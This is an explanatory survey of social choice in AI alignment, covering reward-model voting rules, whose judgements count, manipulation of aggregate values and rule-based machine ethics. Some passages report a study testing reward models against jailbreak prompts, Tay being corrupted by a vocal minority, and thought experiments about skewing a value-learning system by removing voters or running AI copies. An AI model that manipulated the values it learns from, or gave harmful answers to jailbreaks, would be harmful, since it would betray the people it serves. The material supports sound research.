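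In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated the distortion of several methods. In their model, an annotator prefers y to z with probability σ(η × (value of y − value of z)), where η measures how sharply choices follow values. If η is small, people with weak preferences choose almost at random and those with strong preferences choose more consistently, so the comparisons contain some information about the strength of preferences. If η is large, even a slight preference produces a consistent choice.

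In the Pell Grant example, if η is 5, richer users choose the answer without the grant 56% of the time, and poorer users choose the answer with it more than 99% of the time. Overall, the answer with the grant wins 55% of comparisons. If η is 20, richer users choose the answer without the grant 73% of the time, even though their preference is weak, and the answer with the grant wins only 42% of comparisons. Standard training would then favour the answer without the grant, and the average value would be 0.04 instead of 0.20.

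Gölz and his co-authors found that when standard training omits the penalty for moving away from the original model, its worst-case distortion for large η lies between about η and a constant times η². They also proved that with one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. These are worst cases, so a particular chatbot may do much better.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

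Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit of about η/2. It uses maximal lotteries, a voting rule that assigns probabilities to the options instead of choosing a single winner. When annotators compare an answer drawn from a maximal lottery with one drawn from any other set of probabilities, they prefer the lottery's answer at least half the time on average.

In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank A over B over C, 45% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 40. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 0.5, B with 0.4 and C with 0.1. Against a rival that always answers A, the lottery gains 0.1 × 40 = 4 points on average from choosing C and loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points from choosing B, so they tie. The lottery also ties with a rival that always answers B or one that always answers C.

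Standard training would rank B first here, with a Borda score of 1.2, followed by C with 0.95 and A with 0.85. The lottery most often chooses A, the Borda loser, because A is the only answer that beats B. People may find this hard to accept, since 70% of the raters prefer C to A.

If one answer beats every other answer by majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the paraphrase example, it would choose A every time, with or without C. A lottery therefore doesn't guarantee minorities a share of the decisions. The 40% who prefer B would never get their choice, whereas random dictatorship would follow them 40% of the time. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that even extremely close copies can change the probabilities if they aren't exact.

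Nobody can list every answer a chatbot might give, so Nash learning approximates the lottery through self-play. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers annotators would prefer, and then train the chatbot to win such comparisons against other versions of itself. They don't need to fit a single reward to all the answers, which would impose one ranking even when the annotators' preferences form a cycle.

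Nash learning still has no information about how strongly people feel. When there are only two answers, it chooses the one that wins more comparisons, so at η = 20 it would leave out the Pell Grant, just as standard training does.

### Should social choice guide the training?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse human feedback. Procaccia and colleagues report that the paper outlines broad research directions and recommends that training methods be robust to near-copies, because chatbot answers are often very similar.

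Developers who train language models on people's preferences already use a voting rule, whether or not they chose one. If they fit a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons, they get something close to the Borda count. If they first replace the votes on each comparison with the majority's label, they get something close to Copeland's rule. Social choice theory gives them a way to compare these rules and defend their choice.

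The theory does not transfer directly, though. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from a small sample of comparisons to new prompts, new answers and people who were never asked. The reward is also only an intermediate product, so a voting rule may have a desirable property that the trained chatbot lacks, as the failure of unanimity shows. Developers still have to decide which properties matter. In the paraphrase example, someone who values majority support will choose A, while someone who values broad support may prefer B.

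*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* connects training more directly to its effects on people. For people whose values are linear in the features, it describes a trained model by its impact, which is how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver on average than random choices would. A person's gain or loss is the sum of the impact on each feature times her weight for that feature. For example, someone with weights (1, −0.5) gains 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 from an impact of (0.2, 0.1).

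The paper proves that standard training has the same effect as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each question and follows that person's choice. The result requires that the training questions resemble the ones the model will face, and that the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its rewards imply.

This is compatible with the Borda result because the two describe different uses of the same rewards. If developers train the chatbot strongly enough that it always gives the answer with the highest reward, it picks the Borda winner. If it instead chooses answers with the reward model's probabilities, it behaves on average like the random annotator.

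The difference also affects whether annotators answer honestly. Siththaranjan and his co-authors warn that annotators may have a reason to lie, as voters do under the Borda count. In the paraphrase example, the 60% who prefer A could claim to prefer C to B. The scores would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win. Under the lottery, a false answer only makes the model more likely to choose what the annotator dislikes. The impact paper proves that annotators cannot gain by lying if their choices contain no noise and the model keeps the reward model's probabilities.

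The lottery can still produce very low total welfare. If a few people care greatly about something and most others mildly oppose it, the model will usually follow the majority. The impact paper's limits on individual harm can prevent this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise lose too much.

### What researchers have measured

The results on Borda scores, unanimity and distortion are theorems about simplified models. The experiments mostly use reward models or simulations that researchers built. They show that the effects can occur in practice, but they don't measure them in a chatbot the public uses.

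Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of judgement and a third on both, without labels showing which kind each judgement was. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

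| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer got the higher reward | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then used a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range, so the score they used for it is low. This almost halved the jailbreak rate but slightly reduced helpfulness.

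The researchers attribute the mixed model's failures to combining two standards through something like the Borda count. The figures suggest that combining the standards contributed to the failures, but they don't show that the voting rule was responsible, since other ways of merging the data might also have favoured some harmful answers. A separate simulation with a single feature tested the rule itself and found that the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value.

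The impact paper estimated individual preferences for 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers, and calculated how each would fare under different training methods. Some would do worse under standard training than if the model chose at random. The same was true when the researchers maximised total welfare or followed random annotators. Limiting individual losses removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average somewhat. These calculations assume that 15 features and a linear formula describe what each person wants.

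Evidence about the behaviour of trained language models is less specific. The survey by Halpern and colleagues cites research in which training against a reward reduced the variety of a model's answers and amplified majority views. This is expected from the formula for the trained chatbot, because a larger β concentrates probability on the answers with the highest rewards. But these results don't show whether the rewards followed the Borda count.

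Another test is to compare a model's answers to moral dilemmas with those of the Moral Machine's visitors, as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* does. This can show how closely the model resembles the average visitor, but not why. The model may have picked up a preference for sparing children from its original training text, from annotators or from written instructions. Chatbot annotators and Moral Machine visitors are also different groups, so a model could represent its annotators perfectly and still disagree with the visitors.

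## Whose judgements count, and why they should bind

Suppose one developer trains a machine on the judgements of paid annotators, and another uses the answers of people who visited a website. Both could say that their machines follow society's values, yet the machines would sometimes disagree. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper accepted in 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to follow. It has many, and designers pick one of them by making three decisions:

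- Standing: whose judgements count.
- Measurement: how to find out what each of those people thinks.
- Aggregation: how to combine their views.

Any of these decisions can change what the machine does. Baum illustrates the choice of measurement with an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy, and one could argue that either car follows her real view.

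Designers cannot use a vote to settle whose judgements count, because somebody must decide who votes before it can begin. Suppose a town has 100 adults and 40 teenagers and must decide whether its delivery robots should learn from teenagers as well as adults. The adults oppose the idea by 55 to 45 and all the teenagers support it, so it fails if only adults vote but passes by 85 to 55 if everyone does. Each electorate confirms its own membership, so neither result shows which electorate was right. Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

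### Who has standing

A self-driving car's speed also affects people outside it. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers had programmed the car. If the car learns only from its passengers, who gain by arriving sooner, the people who live with its pollution have no influence on how it drives. Its designers may exclude these people without ever noticing.

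Children are a harder case. Elections exclude them on the grounds that they cannot yet make reasoned judgements, but about a quarter of the world's people were under 15 when Baum wrote. Young people also differ from their elders on some moral questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people, so leaving them out changes the result. Parents may speak for their children to some extent.

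Future generations have no one to speak for them. People usually value future benefits less than present ones, so a machine that learns only from the living will probably favour the living, even though people not yet born could vastly outnumber them. Nobody can survey future people, so giving them standing would require someone alive now to vote as their proxy, and the designers would have to choose that person.

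Farm animals raise a similar problem. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and a robot that learned its values from farm managers might treat animals worse than a farmhand with some sympathy for them would. If it also learned from the animals' behaviour, it might find gentler methods or conclude that it should set them free. But its designers would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer a moral view from a cow's behaviour.

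Whose judgements count is a different question from whose interests count. Animals may matter without having a vote, and a machine can protect them because voters want it to or because its designers require it. For beings who cannot form moral judgements, protecting their interests directly seems better than inventing votes for them. That still leaves the question of whom to include. Baum notes that even a designer who ignores voting and simply maximises welfare has to decide whether the welfare of animals and future people counts.

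AI systems might one day have a claim to standing too. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, count mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration as one of two dangers that AI development should avoid. But software is easy to copy, so if every copy had a vote, whoever ran the most copies could outvote a country. If no copy had a vote, people might be disenfranchising a majority simply because it was a majority.

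Political philosophers have proposed two principles of standing, or who should have a say in a decision. The all-subjected principle includes everyone who has to obey the decision, and the all-affected principle includes everyone it affects. For a city's traffic software, the all-subjected principle would include the city's road users, while the all-affected principle might also include people far away whom the traffic's emissions harm. The all-affected principle seems fairer, but who is affected depends partly on which option wins, so a designer cannot always list the voters beforehand.

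### Changing the voters to change the result

Even after designers settle these questions, people can change the outcome by changing the population or its opinions. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, starts with an extreme example in which a machine follows the majority of people currently alive, and 60 people support one policy while 40 support another. If the 40 kill 21 of their opponents, they win by 40 to 39. If AI systems' views also count, the 40 could instead win by running 21 copies of a program that agrees with them.

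Baum applies the example to states. One country builds a very powerful AI system that follows the values of all living people, while a rival spends its money on weapons and then kills everyone in the first country. The machine would then follow the attackers' values. The technology in this thought experiment does not exist, and Baum acknowledges that existing systems of this kind are mainly research projects.

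But past killings have already changed whose values can be surveyed. Indigenous peoples tend to value nature and future generations more than other populations do, according to Baum, and there would be many more Indigenous people today if colonisers had not committed genocide. It is hard to estimate how many more, because imported diseases also killed many of them. A machine that gives equal weight to everyone now alive still gives the killers' descendants more influence than they would have had without the genocide.

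Milder methods include asking loaded questions, spreading disinformation, and giving standing only to one's allies. Sometimes a few persistent people can skew what a system learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene, against the wishes of many others.

Baum counts any action that shifts the aggregate in the direction the actor wants as manipulation, but he does not think all manipulation is bad. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and so does a good argument. Designers therefore need a standard that separates acceptable from unacceptable influence, and the aggregate cannot supply it. For example, killing a voter does not break a rule that counts every living adult, because the rule no longer covers the dead person. A democracy's laws may still forbid the killing, but in a dictatorship without such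 laws, only a moral principle that does not come from a vote would condemn it.

A designer could change the rule to keep counting murdered voters' known opinions. That might remove the incentive to kill them, but the designer would be relying on the judgement that killing people to win a vote is wrong, which did not come from counting votes.

### Are crowds more likely to be right?

Designers who follow society's views still have to make ethical decisions, because they must choose whose views count and what to do about manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues offer a better reason for following society's views than the hope of avoiding such decisions. They argue that individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out when many people's judgements are combined.

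The mathematical basis for this kind of claim is the Condorcet jury theorem. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, report that machine learning researchers use it to explain how a model can outperform the people who labelled its training data. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter independently has the same chance p of choosing the right one. If p is above 0.5, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

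With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, already better than 0.6. Larger groups do much better, but only if p is on the right side of one half:

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
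| 0.6 | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

If each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority in a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong, and the vote count alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose 101 voters choose A over B by 61 to 40. This result is equally likely whether A is right and each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right, or B is right and each voter has a 0.4 chance. To tell which is true, a designer needs evidence of the right answer that doesn't come from the voters. Baum makes the same point about the claim that crowds give better results. Calling results "better" requires an ethical standard, and if that standard is the crowd's own view, the claim is circular.

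The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which a shared prejudice prevents. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right in three-quarters of cases, but only a 30% chance in the remaining quarter, where a common prejudice misleads them. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right 98% of the time. But with the shared prejudice, the majority is almost always right in the first kind of case and almost always wrong in the second, so it is right only 75% of the time, and adding more voters would not improve this.

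Averaging weights, as the crash system does, has the same limitation. If prejudice makes each person's weight on some feature 0.3 too high, and each weight also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 10,000 people's weights reduces that standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the 0.3 error unchanged. Preference models can also add shared errors that the voters did not make. In the ventilator example, a missing feature led every volunteer's model to favour the same wrong patient.

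Conitzer and colleagues wrote only about idiosyncratic mistakes, and they are right about those. Averaging people's judgements removes slips of attention and individual quirks, so it can give a better picture of what a group thinks, though the group may still be wrong.

### Is there a moral truth to track?

Nobody can check a moral average against an independent measurement, an objection Talat and colleagues raised against Delphi. Schuster and Kilov argue that consulting experts does not help. A biopsy can settle a dispute between two dermatologists about a mole, but philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality.

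Supporters of crowdsourcing hope to avoid this problem by having people judge easy cases, which they usually get right, and letting the model extend the pattern to hard ones. This works for faces, where a system trained on clear photographs can recognise people in blurred ones even when human labellers cannot. But someone could find out in another way who is in a blurred photograph. In a choice between the patient who would live longer and the patient who has waited longer, the considerations are already clear, and people disagree about which matters more. Schuster and Kilov conclude that the value of crowdsourcing as a source of knowledge does not extend to controversial moral decisions.

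Another reason to doubt our moral judgements is that natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply this kind of argument to the question of which values AI systems should have. If the argument is sound, everybody may share the same distortions, and adding voters would not remove them. The argument does not prove that our moral beliefs are false, since evolution also shaped our eyesight, which is mostly reliable. But seeing a predator helps an animal only if the predator is there, and it is less obvious that moral attitudes had to be true to be useful.

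If there is no moral truth, the jury theorem does not apply to moral judgements. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) thinks this matter is less urgent than it looks, because a machine can only follow beliefs about values. Even if there are no objective values to make those beliefs accurate, they might be worth following because shared values help people cooperate and settle conflicts.

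### Is it a fair way to decide?

Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for machines when people disagree about morality. He argues that designers should not aim to find the true moral theory and program it in. Even if somebody found it, evidence and argument alone would probably not convince everyone else. He follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will always differ about how to live. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people with good reasons to reject it.

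Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes, because developers owe a justification to the people the systems affect. In their view, telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and gives the people affected the wrong kind of justification.

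A fair procedure can give people a reason to accept a decision they think is wrong. Someone who voted for the losing candidate can still regard the winner as the legitimate president. Schuster and Kilov call this a political reason and distinguish it from the reason we have to trust an expert. It would give the losers in a moral vote a reason to accept the result even if the majority is no wiser than they are.

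But not every way of collecting opinions is a fair procedure. The millions of people who used the Moral Machine were taking part in a research game, not voting on traffic policy. They had no say in which features the model uses or how it combines their answers. People who never visited the site had no vote, although the resulting policy could affect them as pedestrians. In an election, by contrast, everybody knows beforehand that the result will count, the parties can argue their case, and voters can reverse their choice a few years later. A person who loses out because of the website's data could reasonably object that she was never told she could take part in the decision.

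A pool of annotators has a weaker claim. The company chooses them, pays them and writes their instructions, and most of the chatbot's users do not know who they are. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, because both apply abstract principles that can conflict. Two annotators with the same instructions may prefer different answers because one puts honesty first and the other puts reassuring the user first. The paper argues that current methods give annotators too much of this discretion without scrutiny, and it warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false impression of ethical compliance. Unlike annotators, judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and the losing side can often appeal.

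Schuster and Kilov conclude that, with both methods, letting the public contribute data is not enough to make the results legitimate. Legitimacy matters less for a writing assistant that a dissatisfied user can replace than for software that allocates kidneys. Gabriel also thinks less powerful systems may not need democratic endorsement.

The food donation project came closer to a fair procedure because its participants helped set the voting shares and could correct their own models. However, the people who ate the food had no vote.

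Gabriel is doubtful about machines that continually add up people's preferences, but more hopeful about people discussing and voting on the principles that machines should follow. Voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. He admits that somebody must still decide who is represented and which voting procedure to use. He thinks people could compare the alternatives through democratic discussion and build support for the best one, though a perfect system is unlikely.

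He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a version of it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know which position they would occupy more often chose principles for AI that prioritised the worst-off, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness, rather than politics or attitudes to risk, explained the difference.

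These studies suggest a practical way to reduce self-interest, which recruiting more visitors to a website could not do. However, hiding participants' positions does not make them forget their moral beliefs, so people with different beliefs may still disagree behind the veil. Someone who thinks effort should be rewarded might also object that the procedure hides the facts that should decide the matter.

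### What people would want after reflection

A machine could instead follow laundered preferences, the ones people would have without bias or ignorance. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004 for a future machine far more intelligent than people. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then combine these wishes and act on the result. Yudkowsky proposed this partly for fairness, because he thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

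The proposal answers several objections to surveys. If someone favours a patient only because she is wrong about his chances of recovery, correcting her mistake changes her vote. The proposal might also reduce contradictions within each person's views. But it does not settle standing, since somebody still has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, and it makes measurement harder.

Information alone may not be enough. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a cruel one. With more information, someone who enjoys his enemies' suffering might only become better at causing it. Requiring that people also be more like the people they wish to be might help, but a fanatic may wish to be more fanatical.

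Every other detail of the process is also undecided. Baum asks whether the imagined people should reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky preferred groups because he thought social contact would encourage kindness. Baum replies that groups also suffer from conformity and favour their own members. He adds that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Designers must also decide what to do with contradictions that remain after the reflection.

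Baum doubts that more reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong, because bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them. If everyone accepted this, humanity would die out, and Baum thinks common sense is better here.

A defender of extrapolation can reply that Baum has assumed Benatar is wrong. If we trust careful reflection, perhaps we should take Benatar's conclusion more seriously. But most people would take a machine's recommendation of extinction as proof that its method had failed. They would be judging the idealised views by a standard they already held, so the extrapolation would not be their final authority.

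A more cautious designer could correct only people's factual mistakes, or have the machine act only where several ways of idealising their views give the same answer. This would be safer but would leave many disputes unresolved. Where the methods disagree, designers who pick one are again choosing which of society's many possible views the machine should follow.

### Does approval make something right?

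Suppose everyone in a town approves of delivery robots that refuse to serve a small religious minority. Even the minority approves, because after years of such treatment its members think they are entitled to nothing better. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on how people adapt to deprivation in this way. Everyone had an equal vote and nobody disagreed, so standing, measurement and aggregation could all be faultless, but the policy would still seem wrong.

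One reply is that no alternative avoids human judgement. Designers who overrule the town act on their own moral views, which may be worse. This is a good reason to be careful about overruling people, but it does not show that what they approve of is right. Designers can also give reasons, which the town can then dispute, while a tally of votes doesn't include any.

Some philosophers close the gap by defining a right action as one that follows principles people would agree to, or could not reasonably reject, under fair conditions. The robots' policy would fail this test, because members of the minority could reasonably reject it if they knew they deserved better. But this definition gives authority only to agreement under fair conditions. The recorded choices of website visitors or annotators are at most weak evidence of what that agreement would be.

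The best reply is that a vote can have authority without being right. A tax law can bind people who correctly believe it is a mistake, because a society needs common rules and everyone had a fair say in making them. A moral vote could bind people in the same way if it met the standard of fairness that surveys and annotator pools mostly fail to meet, but even a fair election would not give a persecuted minority a good reason to accept their persecution.

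### Rights that no vote may override

Many people would use rights to set that limit. Gabriel argues that some practices may be so oppressive or harmful that designers should build constraints against them, even if the practices have wide support in a society. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which derives guidelines for AI from Rawls's theory, begins with the rule that a system must not threaten any individual's basic liberties. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that when norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must support citizens' rights and serve the worst-off fairly.

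One argument for such rights is that votes include preferences about how other people should live. Suppose 1,000 people each gain 0.01 units of satisfaction from seeing a man barred from a service because they dislike his private life, and he loses 5 units. Their total gain of 10 units exceeds his loss, so a machine that maximises total satisfaction will bar him. Even a method that gives minorities a proportional share of decisions would not reliably protect him, because he is a minority of one. If he had a right to equal treatment, the vote would not decide whether he could use the service.

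Rights also protect the vote itself. Equal standing has little value if one group can kill or intimidate another before the count. A right to life explains why this is wrong, whereas a rule that counts only the survivors' votes does not. Someone who values voting because it respects people as equals therefore already has a reason to accept some limits on what a vote may decide.

People disagree about rights too, so designers who choose a list of them could be accused of imposing their own. Gabriel answers that human rights have unusually broad support. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them, and people can agree on a right for different reasons. This makes a list of human rights easier to defend than one designer's theory. Yet wide agreement is still a form of approval, and Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices. His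 warning against tying AI too closely to present morality is a reason to keep the list open to revision without letting each new majority rewrite it.

There is also a choice about how much the rights should cover. Rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care give a machine more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. Neither kind settles which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Both have a right not to be killed, and if there is a right to health care, both have that too. The hospital still has to choose, and a vote may be a reasonable way to do it if people who could one day be in either patient's position had a say.

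## Systems built from explicit moral rules

A right that no vote may override works as a rule, and a machine can follow rules without a model of anyone's preferences. A rule-based system derives its moral decisions from principles or duties that its designers have stated explicitly. It describes the situation with predicates, statements that are true or false, such as "the patient has refused the medicine". It then works out which actions the rules require, allow or forbid, resolves any conflicts between the rules, and chooses among the actions that remain.

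Most early work in machine ethics started from an explicit moral theory. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 systems. They classified 15 systems as following only duties and nine as judging actions only by their consequences. Most of the others mixed theories, let the user choose a theory or fitted no category. Logic was the most common technique, and only about 10% of the papers relied purely on learning. The categories are imprecise. For example, the 15 duty-based systems include the crash system of Noothigattu and colleagues, although its weights come from website visitors and nobody programmed a duty into it.

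### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Many rule-based systems use deontic logic, which adds operators for moral status to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that p is permitted and F(p) that p is forbidden. The first operator is enough to define the other two:

- F(p) = O(not p)
- P(p) = not O(not p)

The standard version adds two principles. The first is that if doing p always involves doing q, then an obligation to do p implies an obligation to do q. The second is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

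Suppose a care robot's designers have told it never to deceive its patient, and she refuses a pill. Let d stand for "the robot deceives the patient" and m for "the robot hides the pill in her food".

1. O(not d). This is the designers' rule.
2. If m, then d, because hiding the pill is a way of deceiving her.
3. If not d, then not m. This follows from line 2.
4. O(not m). This follows from lines 1 and 3.
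5. F(m). This follows from line 4 and the definition of F.

The robot may not hide the pill in her food, although no rule mentions food. But suppose the designers also require it to make sure she takes her medicine, and hiding the pill is the only way left. By the same reasoning, hiding the pill is then both obligatory and forbidden. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that kept reasoning could derive any obligation, including one to set fire to the building.

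Designers therefore have to decide which rule gives way. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a supervisor, developed by Neufeld and colleagues, that applies deontic logic to agents trained through rewards. Designers can make such an agent prioritise rescuing a drowning person over not pushing anyone off a bridge. This gives them more control over its behaviour but commits them to an ethics of duty. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) reports newer logics for resolving conflicts between norms and for verifying ethical properties over time. It objects that these logics give only the verdicts "permitted", "forbidden" or "obligatory", and proposes converting each norm into a degree of compliance that a robot's control system can use.

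Rules can also make planning easier. *Bounded Morality* (2026) represents them by giving any plan that breaks a rule a score of minus infinity, so the machine has fewer plans to search. But the number of acceptable plans usually falls as the machine considers more people and looks further ahead. If 5% of the remaining plans break a rule at each step, about 60% are left after ten steps and 0.6% after a hundred.

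In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), an agent with a rule to avoid hazard zones carries out tasks in a simulated search and rescue. Before each action, it compares the state that the action would produce with the states that other available actions would produce, and it switches if one of these is better by its rule. Unlike the study's utilitarian agent, it does not look for victims beyond those in its assigned task, because its rule concerns only hazards.

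### Testing the reasons for an action

Deontic logic determines what follows from a set of duties, but designers still have to choose the duties. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to derive ethical rules from consistency alone, without asking anyone for moral judgements. They argue that every action rests on reasons and so follows an "action plan" of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Anyone who thinks certain reasons justify her own action must accept that they justify the same action for everyone else to whom they apply.

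Suppose a man steals a watch because he would like a new one and can get away with it. Call these conditions C and the theft A. His plan passes the first test only if

◇ Possible[C(a) and A(a) and, for every x, C(x) ⇒ A(x)]

Here a is the man, ⇒ means that a person treats the conditions as sufficient reason for the action, and ◇ means that the man can rationally believe what follows. He would have to believe that he could still steal the watch for these reasons if everyone with the same reasons stole one too. He cannot rationally believe this, because shops would then lock up their watches and he would no longer get away with it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) applies the same test to plans for autonomous vehicles.

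The result depends on how a person describes his reasons. An ambulance driver might turn on the siren because heavy traffic is making him late for a meeting with his boss. This situation is so rare that he could get away with it even if every driver in it did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of his reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he must not be late. If every driver acted on that reason, the city would crack down on the misuse of sirens.

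A second test protects autonomy. A plan fails if it interferes with another person's plan when the conditions for both could hold at once. For example, a stranger violates a woman's autonomy by pulling her back when she plans to cross an empty street. If a car is coming that she hasn't noticed, the stranger may pull her back, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. The third test requires the action with the greatest expected utility among those that pass the first two.

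McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that a machine would need to understand belief, rationality and other people's reasons to apply these tests, which goes far beyond recognising patterns. Hooker and Kim's 2018 proposal partly avoids this objection because the programmer applies the tests and the machine follows the resulting rules. But a machine that meets a situation its programmer never considered would have to apply the tests itself.

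McDonald also thinks the autonomy test is too strict. If two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, the one who reaches it first thwarts the other's plan without doing anything wrong. A defender of the test could reword each plan as "take the brie if I get there first", which removes the conflict, but the verdict then depends on the wording again.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) gives a more detailed logic for Kant's test, which checks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. In one example, Karli wants money for travel and considers borrowing it from Jan on a false promise to repay. The proof assumes that someone else also wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. If everyone who wanted travel money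 made false promises, nobody would believe Karli's. She would then be willing a world in which her promise both does and does not get her the money, so her plan is impermissible.

Under the logic, it is also wrong to murder a rival for a job or to never help anyone, and a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save her life. A simple rule against harm would need an exception for the surgeon. But the third background fact is too strong. It implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust, so Karli's own lie would produce the contradiction even if nobody copied her. Olson acknowledges that people can still rely on promises despite occasional lies, and that the logic needs ways to express "few" and "most". He also admits that the logic might permit a murder if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

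### Duties with numbers

Anderson and Anderson ask ethicists for judgements and turn the answers into an explicit principle. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties and must judge which is stronger when duties conflict. In 2006, Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested the idea in MedEthEx, a system for one type of medical dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations of them. It needed four training cases to learn a principle that covered the rest.

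*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any domain where ethicists can agree on cases. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, names the ethically relevant features and says which action is better. Each feature creates a duty to maximise or minimise it, and a whole number records how far an action satisfies or violates that duty. The system represents each case as a list of the differences between the two actions' numbers.

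One of their examples is whether a car should take control from its driver. A positive number in the table means the preferred action does better on that duty.

| Situation | Preferred action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
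| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to hospital with a passenger | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and is not braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

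GenEth learns from these cases by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. Each case is a positive example, and swapping its two actions gives a negative one. The principle consists of alternative clauses, each setting minimum differences between the actions on the duties. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every example passes, then raises them until the negative examples fail. If this also excludes a positive example, it adds another clause.

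In the first case, only autonomy distinguishes the preferred action from the other, so GenEth learns to prefer an action whose difference on autonomy is at least −1. The second case breaks this rule because the better action has a difference of −2 on autonomy. GenEth then learns to prefer an action if it is better on staying in lane by at least 1, or if its differences on staying in lane and autonomy are both at least −1. The third case already fits this two-clause principle, so GenEth doesn't change it.

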